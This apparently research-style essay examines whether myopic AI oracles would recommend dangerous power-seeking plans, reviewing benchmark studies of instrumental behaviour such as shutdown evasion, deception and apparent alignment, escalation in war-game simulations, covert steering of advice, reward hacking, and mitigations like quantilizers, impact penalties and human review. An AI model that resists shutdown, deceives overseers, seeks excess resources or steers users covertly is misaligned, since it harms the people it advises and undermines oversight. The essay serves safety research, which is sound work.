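The argument has the same structure in each case, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to accept it for conquering a galaxy. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why curing cancer is more like conquering a galaxy than like playing chess.

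One commenter answered that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level. He was interested in the *first* AI that can do each task. An extremely powerful optimiser would be dangerous on almost any task, but an earlier system might be much better at science than at taking over the world.

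The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, has since provided a test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof. In a four-page note quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), he wrote that he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

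Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work took about six weeks and produced roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

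So difficulty alone doesn't make a task dangerous. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, and an AI that knows a great deal about the outside world helped to solve it by doing mathematics. This supports Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who already thought it plausible in 2021 that an AI could prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without becoming dangerous. Science seemed riskier to him for three reasons that don't apply to this proof: people rather than machines have to judge the answers, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments.

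The case also provides little evidence about planning questions. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so no answer can score higher by including a takeover. If someone had instead asked an oracle for the plan most likely to get the Riemann hypothesis proved within six weeks, it might have recommended renting every available data centre and hiring rival teams' best mathematicians. The subject would have been just as abstract, but the answer would have been a list of actions to take in the world.

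A chess program chooses only among legal moves. By contrast, a reader commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines an oracle that can recommend anything that helps to beat a grandmaster. It advises the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster, who had an affair there, understands the threat and loses on purpose. How isolated a task is therefore depends more on the set of answers the system can give than on the topic.

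The Riemann proof also doesn't show how many more resources a less well-equipped asker would have needed to acquire. Another commenter argues that people with enough resources for a problem solve it, while others first look for more. Alpöge worked at a company that had already gathered the computing power to build Claude.

### Three selection rules

Suppose somebody asks a consequence-blind oracle how to found a billion-dollar company within five years. This is a useful test because the task is hard, it involves the outside world, and people have done it.

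If the oracle picks the plan with the highest chance of success, Bensinger and Turner should agree that the plan may well be dangerous. One commenter on Ngo's list suggested that the easiest way to get a billion-dollar company might be to build a modest software company and then destabilise the government, causing enough hyperinflation to make the company worth a billion dollars. The oracle gains nothing from the inflation, but it would still pick this plan if it were the most likely to succeed. Ngo might reply that an early system wouldn't be able to work out such a plan, but this protection disappears as systems improve.

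The oracle could instead predict the plan a typical expert would write. An experienced founder would probably recommend raising money, hiring engineers and taking customers from competitors. These steps acquire resources, but only on the scale founders usually consider. On Turner's account, the oracle incurs whatever alignment tax the expert would have incurred. Most such plans would fail, since most new companies never come close to a billion dollars.

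Bensinger's argument is stronger against this rule when no expert could plan how to reach the goal. Nobody today could write a working plan for fast whole-brain emulation, so an accurately predicted expert plan would not work. The user might then ask for the plan an expert would write *if it were going to succeed*. This changes the selection rule, even though the question still mentions an expert. As in the harder vaccine problem, rare and ruthless plans now get more weight, and a plan far better than any expert's would have to come from some other kind of search.

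Finally, people could carry out only the plans they approve. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Nobody would struggle to choose between them. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents matters here, because an agent might carry out the first plan before anyone had seen it. But the inflation plan might reach the founder as a proposal to lend heavily in a foreign currency, with no mention of what the loans would do to the country.

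Approval also depends on the oracle offering a plan worth approving. Commenters on the Wentworth dialogue disagreed about how much it matters if good plans are very rare. One pointed out that finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of selection, and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes only about 33. Another objected that a careful person might need ten hours to judge each plan. At that rate, finding a one-in-ten-billion plan would take about 11 million years.

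The first commenter answered that developers could train a network to imitate people's judgements, and that people could compare plans instead of waiting for a perfect one. Even a judgement about which of two bad plans is better can guide training. The other commenter doubted that this would always work, because a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games might not become a strong player by learning from its lucky wins.

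They disagree about why good plans are rare. If the oracle has learned from people who care about more than success, many of its plans may already be acceptable, and the reviewer only has to reject the exceptions. If it searches for whatever works, the reviewer has to work against that search every time and may approve a bad plan after missing one well-disguised step.

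## What language models propose after training on single responses

Language models are the closest existing systems to an oracle that answers planning questions, and many people already ask them for plans. Much of their training also resembles myopic training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further in several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on the model's code.

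In their simplest form, all these stages treat each response separately. A model that writes a business plan gets its score as soon as it finishes, and its reward doesn't change if the business grows or the owner returns with another question. Its reward horizon is a single answer. The same was true of the oracle that wrote the thirty-year water plan, which a panel of engineers rated that afternoon.

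Training on single responses differs from training a myopic oracle in several ways. One reward covers the whole response, which may be thousands of words long, so training can reinforce an early step that only helps near the end. MONA would reward such steps separately, but ordinary post-training doesn't. Developers also train models on long tasks with tools, where one reward may depend on hundreds of actions. And they often collect preference data from the model's own answers, so what the model writes now can affect what later training rewards. This can strengthen a bias even though no answer is rewarded for strengthening it.

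### InstrumentalEval

Several studies of how post-training affects instrumental behaviour use the benchmark InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He, Yuexin Li and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Its 76 handwritten scenarios fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model being tested writes one response to each scenario, and another model judges whether the response shows the relevant behaviour. No category is devoted to acquiring money, staff or computing power.

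*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) summarises the 2025 paper's main finding as stronger tendencies towards instrumental goals in models trained with reinforcement learning, such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that optimising for performance may strengthen unintended traits, but finished models differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

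The scenarios also tend to ask the model what it would do itself. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks how it would handle them, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that proposes something underhand may just be following that hint.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of problem in research on scheming AI. They compare that research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed his recordings and saw that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimp Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues want fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions and a clearer statement of what would count as evidence.

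### One model at sixteen stages of training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a single model through its post-training rather than comparing unrelated models. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released checkpoints, or versions saved during post-training. They tested 16 checkpoints: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, 13 during reinforcement learning and the final release. Each checkpoint answered the same 76 InstrumentalEval tasks. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a second judge.

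The table shows five of the checkpoints. Its last column gives the agreement a second judge would have reached by calling every answer harmless.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers, according to GPT-4o | Agreement between the two judges | Agreement if the second judge found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
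| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

According to GPT-4o, the rate of instrumental answers nearly doubled before falling to less than half its starting level. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final release, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. If each of those 16 tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, at least 13 would have changed to non-instrumental answers about once in 94 times.

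The paper's own tests also indicate that the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although it reports them inconsistently. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, and the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same two tests. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. The researchers didn't test the stages in between.

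The judges' labels are a bigger problem than the p-values. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on 69% of labels on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. But a judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed with GPT-4o about 68% of the time on average. At ten of the 16 checkpoints, including the first and last, Gemini agreed with GPT-4o exactly as often as such a judge would. Gemini therefore seems to have found hardly any instrumental answers at any stage. If so, the rise and fall depend entirely on GPT-4o's labels. Alparslan and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of the answers, which would help settle which judge was right.

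The researchers also cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Reasoning models often generate long reasoning before their final answer. If the later checkpoints generated longer reasoning, the limit may have removed the part of the response where an instrumental step would have appeared.

Even if GPT-4o's labels are right, the results don't show that a short reward horizon reduces instrumental behaviour. The rate rose during preference training and eventually fell during reinforcement learning, though both rewarded single responses. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on what the checking program measures. A program that checks mathematics or code gives a model little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. The same training could have a different effect if the program scored plans by their chance of success, since gathering resources would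 then often raise the score.

They also point out that later training may have made certain responses rarer without removing whatever produces them. For example, a model's written reasoning might mention appearing aligned less often because the model thinks about it less, or because it writes fewer of those thoughts down.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the stage of training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran InstrumentalEval on Qwen3, a family of open models, and added one of two short instructions to each prompt. One told the model to prioritize finishing the task without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed, while the other told it to be transparent and comply with anyone who overrode it. For the 30-billion-parameter Instruct version, the rate of instrumental answers was 81.7% with the first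 instruction and 2.8% with the second. This gap of 79 percentage points is more than twice the gap between the OLMo-3 checkpoints with the highest and lowest rates.

The same trained model received both instructions, so its reward horizon was the same each time. Asking an oracle for a plan "whatever it takes" may have much the same effect as the first instruction.

### Does preference training encourage requests for resources?

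Hahm and colleagues tested whether preference training can amplify a habit raters don't want. They used the fact that a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. If answers with some irrelevant feature also happen to be better, raters will keep choosing them, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn to give higher scores for the feature itself.

Their main example was the word "AI". They trained a language model so that its answers containing the word were usually more helpful than its answers without it. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 usually ranked the one without "AI" higher. But after they fine-tuned the language model on these rankings, the share of its answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

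The researchers also used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. This makes the effect easy to calculate. If a fraction b of answers has the feature, and those answers always score higher than the rest, the chance of picking one is

1 − (1 − b)^N

The formula gives 91% when b is 45.4% and there are four answers to choose from. Hahm and colleagues measured 81.6% with four answers and 97.2% with sixteen in one version of the experiment, so the actual advantage was slightly less than complete.

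Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases, including resource acquisition, which here meant asking the user for more information, data or resources. All nine became more common as N rose. However, they tested resource acquisition only by choosing among finished answers, and they had built the link between bias and quality into the model themselves. In a control experiment with the word "AI", the rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with a weak link, but it didn't rise without one. They leave open whether such links arise in normal training.

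For plans, the link between resource requests and reward may arise without anyone designing it. A plan to develop a vaccine with eight laboratories is usually better than a plan to do it with one, and a sensible rater will prefer it. After thousands of such comparisons, a reward model might learn to score plans higher for larger resource requests, even well past the point where the extra resources help. Rewarding each plan separately would not prevent this, because every comparison already concerns single responses. Raters could weaken the link by also comparing plans that reach the same result with different amounts of resources.

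### Most tests measure actors

Most tests of instrumental or aggressive behaviour let the model decide what to do, whereas an oracle only advises. *Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark published in 2026, gives models tasks to carry out as agents and records behaviour such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. It reports such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs across ten models, or 5.1%. The tasks differ in how useful the behaviour would be and whether the model can reach the goal honestly, so they supply some of the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

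Crisis simulations also put models in charge, but their results are much less consistent. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) had models play the governments of rival countries. All five models studied escalated in some form and tended to start arms races. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. But *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models chose "escalate" only once in more than 700 decisions about geopolitical scenarios.

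The goal and deadline may explain some of the disagreement. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), two AI-run countries in a border dispute avoided war when they could set their own aims, even when one was given more nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict became nuclear.

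League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves. Both results still fit the argument about planning questions, since the person asking sets the goal and the deadline. A model that behaves mildly without an assigned goal may behave much less mildly when given one.

Some studies motivated by the use of models as advisers test them as decision-makers instead. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether officials could safely use models to suggest courses of action, but they tested a model playing eight countries. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) likewise begins with systems that advise commanders and then tests a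 model's decisions in a simulated crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also measures decisions, but it compares six models with business students who were given the same prompts and menus of actions.

Research on companies and public policy has similar gaps. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), models play executives who reallocate a firm's resources. The paper notes that in earlier benchmarks, models could write coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors. Those findings measure skill, which doesn't show how many takeovers the strategies included. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models themselves vote on policies, in some versions after scoring the benefits over periods of up to 30 years.

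### Models as advisers

Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human military strategists and shape their discussions.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how often models advise accumulating resources. Experts wrote 400 scenarios in which a country faces a choice, and seven models from 2024 recommended one of two or three prepared options. A hundred scenarios concerned alliances. In some of these, a country could either balance against a rising power or pursue "power maximization", which meant building up its capabilities and seeking dominance. Models generally recommended power maximization least often, except for Qwen2 72B when it advised China, the United States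 or India.

This preference for balancing is mildly reassuring, but the overall shares exaggerate it because balancing was available in every alliance scenario and power maximization only in some. The advice on using force was less restrained, and the same model's advice varied with the country it was advising. When given two options, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while no model did so for China, India or Russia.

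Giving a model prepared options also hides what it would have proposed by itself. Jensen and colleagues found that models tended to avoid extreme interventions when a middle option was available, but a planning oracle would first have to come up with that option itself.

Only one of these studies, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), tested the same model as both investor and adviser. It gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of whether people keep putting money into a failing investment. As an investor responsible for an earlier choice, the model gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported a vice-president's proposal to put more money into the failing division.

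The model showed restraint in both roles, but this changed when two copies worked together. They persisted with a bad investment in 99.2% of trials when they deliberated as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. Persisting with a bad investment is different from gathering resources or power. The study is better evidence that a model's role affects its recommendations than that advisers avoid dangerous plans.

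Models also "covertly steer advice toward their own opinions", according to the subtitle of *Advising or Convincing?* (2026). The researchers first make a model choose a side on a question without a correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They then ask it to argue for a side, to help someone think through a hypothetical decision, or to advise a user who really faces the decision. The paper doesn't count steps that acquire resources, but its method of asking a model the same question in several roles would work well for studying plans.

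### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the plans of two models that differ only in their reward horizon. All the OLMo-3 checkpoints came from training on single responses, so that study has no long-horizon model for comparison. MONA's experiments varied the horizon while keeping the feedback the same, but the models wrote code and processed loans instead of advising people.

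A direct test would train two copies of the same base model to answer planning questions from simulated clients, with the same raters scoring every plan in the same way. The short-horizon copy would learn only from the score for each plan. The long-horizon copy would learn from the total score over perhaps twenty questions from one client, whose later questions would depend on the earlier advice. The long-horizon copy could therefore raise its total by steering the client towards easier questions or by making the client dependent on it.

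The researchers would have to score both copies' plans the same way. If raters judged one copy's plans while the other copy earned reward from simulated profits, any difference between the plans could come from the scoring rather than the reward horizon. Training results can also vary by chance, so the researchers would need several training runs of each kind.

Both copies would then answer a new set of neutrally worded questions that don't invite hidden or ruthless steps. Half the questions would ask for results within one year and half within ten, which would separate the plan horizon from the reward horizon. The researchers could also ask a second version of each question that makes the model the decision-maker, to find out how far the existing tests of actors apply to advice.

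Raters who didn't know which copy had written a plan would divide it into steps and mark each as ordinary or dangerous, based on its scale, its irreversibility and how much control it takes from others. They would also record whether each step benefits the client or the adviser. *Utility Engineering* (2025) shows why a single label for power would be too crude. It measured models' own preferences for coercive and non-coercive power separately, and found that larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power but moderately favoured non-coercive power. Two raters should code every plan, and the researchers should report how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance. Mixing in plans by human experts would show how many dangerous steps a person would recommend.

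The test would have to be much larger than InstrumentalEval. If 10% of the long-horizon copy's plans and 5% of the short-horizon copy's plans contained a dangerous step, the researchers would need about 430 plans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 76 plans from each, they would probably miss it.

If reward horizons affect only the oracle's own incentives, the long-horizon copy should recommend more steps that benefit the oracle. Both copies should recommend about the same number of dangerous steps that benefit the client, and more of them when the client asks for results over ten years. If the short-horizon copy recommended fewer takeovers on the client's behalf, myopic training might be changing the content of plans, or that copy might be worse at planning. Comparing only plans with similar chances of success would help tell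 these explanations apart.

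## Ways to keep unwanted steps out of recommended plans

Nobody has run that comparison yet. Besides changing the oracle's incentives, people who want safer plans can change the question, the selection rule, or what happens to a plan before anyone carries it out. Each of these three measures sacrifices some usefulness and can fail.

### Narrowing the question

Users can keep unwanted steps out by asking the oracle for something other than a plan. A health ministry that wants a vaccine within ten years could give the oracle a list of 500 candidate molecules and ask which one will provoke the strongest immune response. The answer is a name from the list, so it can't include taking over laboratories. A mathematical question is safer still if a program can check the proof.

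The ministry then has to plan the trials, manufacturing and distribution itself. If it drops the list and asks for any molecule that works, it loses some protection, because the oracle may design one that nobody can check, as in Yudkowsky's DNA sequence example.

If the ministry needs a plan, it can shorten the horizon from ten years to three. The best plans then stop at two or four laboratories, but they succeed only about 19% of the time. The ministry also restores the longer horizon if it scores each three-year plan by how well it prepares for the next one.

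A stated budget reduces the chance of success less. If the plan may use at most eight laboratories, the ministry still has a 94% chance. A budget in money is riskier, because it favours whatever the ministry can take without paying. If training new virologists is expensive and requisitioning the malaria laboratories is free, a tight budget makes requisitioning more attractive. The budget therefore has to include whatever the plan takes from other people, at its value to them.

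### Asking for a plan that is good enough

The ministry can ask for a plan with at least a 90% chance of success instead of the plan most likely to succeed. Two years of expansion would give it only an 81% chance, but three years are enough. The three-year plan is about six percentage points less likely to succeed than the highest-scoring plan, and the ministry builds 248 fewer laboratories.

However, the target only sets a minimum. Every plan with three to nine years of expansion meets it, so an oracle that picked one of these seven at random would recommend more than eight laboratories six times out of seven. Turner and Tadepalli prove a related result about many goals. If one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, choosing at random among all outcomes above a threshold still favours the larger set under most arrangements of the values. The ministry therefore needs to add a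 second instruction, such as picking the smallest plan that meets the target. As with the budget, the measure of a plan's size has to include what the plan takes from others.

The right target also depends on how hard the problem is. In the harder version of the vaccine example, no plan reaches 5%, and even a 4% target requires eight years of expansion. Good-enough targets therefore help least with the very hard goals that worry Bensinger.

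MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces work by the researcher Jessica Taylor, raises a different objection. A system that only has to do well enough might build another system that maximises, since maximising is a very effective way to do well enough. For the ministry, this could mean putting a powerful AI in charge of the vaccine programme and telling it to succeed by any means. Such a plan might easily reach 90%, and it could look small because it has only one step.

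### Choosing at random from a trusted source's better plans

Taylor designed the quantilizer partly with this objection in mind. It starts with a trusted source of plans, such as those public-health experts would write, ranks the plans by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If experts would rarely hand the programme to a powerful AI, a quantilizer will rarely recommend doing so.

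Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this work. If the source produces plan a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The same limit applies to expected harm. If h(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and h is never negative, then

𝔼_Q[h] ≤ 𝔼_D[h] / q

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the source's average harm, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody has listed or measured the possible harms.

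Suppose 1,000 experts each write a plan for the ministry. In 500 of the plans the ministry never expands, in 300 it expands for one year, in 150 for two, in 45 for three and in four for four. A single expert recommends eight years. The selection rules then compare as follows:

| Selection rule | Chance of a vaccine | Chance of building 256 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Any expert's plan, at random | 55% | 0.1% |
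| Random choice from the top 10% | 88% | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 97% | 10% |
| Highest-scoring plan | Almost 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-ranked plans, such as the top 10%, which captures most of the benefit of ranking them and keeps extreme plans rare. But it can't recommend a plan that the source of its plans would never write, so it wouldn't help with a goal like fast whole-brain emulation.

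The protection a quantilizer gives also depends on the distribution it samples from. Turner and Tadepalli show that a quantilizer that treats all options as equally likely still favours the larger set of options for most goals. For a single hard goal, sampling from the best plans out of all possible ones would be close to picking Bensinger's random successful plan.

A learned imitation of experts is safer than that, but it can be wrong about what they would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a related method that penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. They found that it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if the trusted policy is only a Bayesian model's prediction of one. A quantilizer limits departures differently but has a similar weakness. If an uncertain model gives a 1% probability to a ruthless plan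 that no expert would write, a quantilizer with q = 10% may pick that plan one time in ten.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit on how much likelier a plan can become multiplies with each decision. If the ministry makes three decisions in a row and picks each from the top 10%, the combined plan can be 1,000 times as likely as under the source, compared with 10 times if it picks the whole plan at once. A quantilizer should therefore choose whole plans.

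Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score left out part of what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, an agent that maximised the score trapped the ball bouncing between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than maximisers by the designer's real standard in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of human play to learn from and could only approximate the ideal choice.

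A related rule makes high-scoring options more likely to be chosen without ruling out the rest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection, and that this rule added about 8 or 9 percentage points at its better settings. Most of that gain disappeared when the rule favored high-scoring options only very slightly.

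### Penalising plans that change what people can do

Quantilizers avoid unusual plans, whether or not those plans are harmful. Impact penalties instead lower a plan's score according to how much it changes. The best-known is attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and two colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). In the form given by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an agent in state s that takes action a receives

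R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s, a₀)

R is the ordinary reward. Each Q_i measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after the action, a₀ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both sums run over all the other goals. Relative reachability, a similar method, penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach other states, which encourages reversible actions.

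Turner described one of the experiments on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. An agent can reach its target by pushing a box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or by taking a slightly longer path around it. With the penalty, the agent takes the longer path. The other goals used in the penalty can be random, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in larger games.

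The penalty also applies to gains in ability. A ministry with 256 laboratories could do many things that it couldn't do with one, so a plan to build them would lose points even if nobody else suffered.

This formula needs several changes when an oracle writes the plan and people carry it out. It measures the AI's abilities, partly because, as Turner told AXRP, it is hard to specify everything a human could do. The AI's abilities are a reasonable substitute for human abilities while people can still correct the AI. But a ministry's plan hardly affects what the oracle can do, so the Q_i have to measure what the ministry, the malaria researchers and their patients could do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes several methods that already account for other agents' or a human's ability to act.

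The penalty should also treat gains and losses differently. A successful vaccine would let millions of people do more, and the original formula would penalise the plan for this. It would make more sense to penalise the ministry's gains in control and everyone else's losses.

The comparison with doing nothing also needs care. The original method repeats it afresh at every step. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of an agent that opens a door on its way out of a house, letting in wind that will break a vase. Closing the door would now change what is about to happen, so the penalty discourages it. For a written plan, the ministry can compare the whole plan with having no plan, but under the original formula this could reward a plan for cancelling its own benefits. In Filan's extreme example, an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed. Penalising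 only other people's losses removes that reward.

Even a well-designed penalty needs the right strength, λ. Suppose the ministry has a 94% chance of success if it converts the malaria laboratories and 90% if it trains new scientists. Converting the laboratories would lower the malaria institute's chance of meeting its own target from 30% to 5%. If we ignore the scaling, a λ of 0.1 takes only 0.025 off the first plan's score, so that plan still scores higher. A λ of 1 takes off 0.25, so the second plan scores higher. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ. Turner expects competition to push organisations towards allowing more impact than is safe.

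### Asking the oracle about side effects

Someone has to estimate how each plan would affect the malaria institute, and the oracle is the obvious choice. The ministry can ask it what else the plan would do. The Scientist AI's guardrail already does this for a list of harms, but open questions can also uncover harms that nobody listed. The main drawback is the time this takes, though people will also reject some good plans because of alarming forecasts.

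A consequence-blind oracle can still forecast what its plan would do. It gains nothing if the ministry adopts the plan, so it has no reason to hide that malaria research would end. Its forecast should be honest under three conditions:

- **Its reward for the forecast doesn't depend on how people judge the plan.** If a panel rates the plan and its list of side effects together, the oracle may do best by writing an effective plan with a short list. The ministry should ask about side effects separately and reward only accuracy.
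- **The question describes the right world.** An unread plan has no side effects, so a question to a counterfactual oracle has to assume that people carry out the plan. To score such forecasts against real results, people sometimes have to carry out a plan, as in the dairy cooperative's random trials.
- **The question has one best answer.** "What are the side effects?" lets the oracle choose what to mention, and twenty trivial effects would be a truthful reply. "How likely is the malaria institute to close within five years?" leaves much less room. To find out which questions to ask, the ministry could have the oracle predict what malaria researchers would write if they objected to the plan.

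An honest forecast can still miss a hazard, since Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the training data contain enough information to recognise it.

### Having people inspect the plan

People can read a written plan before anyone acts on it, take advice on it and refuse it. They can also show it to those it would affect, who may spot unwanted steps. For example, the malaria researchers would probably notice a proposal to requisition their buildings.

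But *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* warns that people may fail to recognise a harmful plan and that good plans may be rare. These problems make each other worse. Suppose reviewers approve every good plan and catch 90% of harmful ones. If one plan in ten is harmful, only about 1% of approved plans will be harmful. If nine in ten are harmful, that figure rises to 47%.

Most recent measurements of how well reviewers find planted flaws concern AI reviewers. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment plans that language models had reconstructed from published papers, and made a flawed copy of each. The typical plan had about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed about 2% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 saw each pair twice, once in each order, and picked the sound plan both times for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. When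 it scored each plan separately, it scored the sound one higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models often noticed the flaw but excused it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific. The researchers removed the easiest pairs and estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw, so the models may do better on ordinary plans than they did in these tests. But the models had only one planted flaw to find in each plan and, in the main test, a sound version for comparison. A ministry reviewing a single long plan would have neither advantage.

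Missing information seems especially hard to spot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and in the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted something. A recommended plan, like the disguised inflation plan for founding a billion-dollar company, can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some systems may have found more errors by objecting to more things.

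Thorough checking works when there is a source to check against. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs that reported nine financial figures. It caught none of the planted errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The ministry has no equivalent of company accounts for checking whether a step will harm malaria research.

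The evidence about human reviewers is less direct. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. They judged the faulty ones less accurately than the sound ones. Those who first had to identify the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, but not significantly fewer than people who got no such prompt. Several of these comparisons reversed after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, so the study doesn't settle how to help reviewers.

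Experts also vary widely in how much they defer to AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only about 7% of 560 assessments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this tendency to defer varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

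A plan that looks fine can also go wrong in the details. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an AI agent got 235 of 717 everyday tasks wrong even though it had a plan of the highest quality for each one. It often chose the right action but filled in a detail incorrectly. People carrying out the ministry's plan would have to fill in many more details.

None of these studies planted a step that gathers money or power, so they show only roughly how often reviewers would miss one. They do suggest that the ministry could use several different reviewers, ask them what the plan leaves out, and show them a milder plan for comparison. Ebadian and colleagues found that every model did better when it compared two plans than when it scored each plan on its own, and that naming the type of flaw to look for helped considerably.

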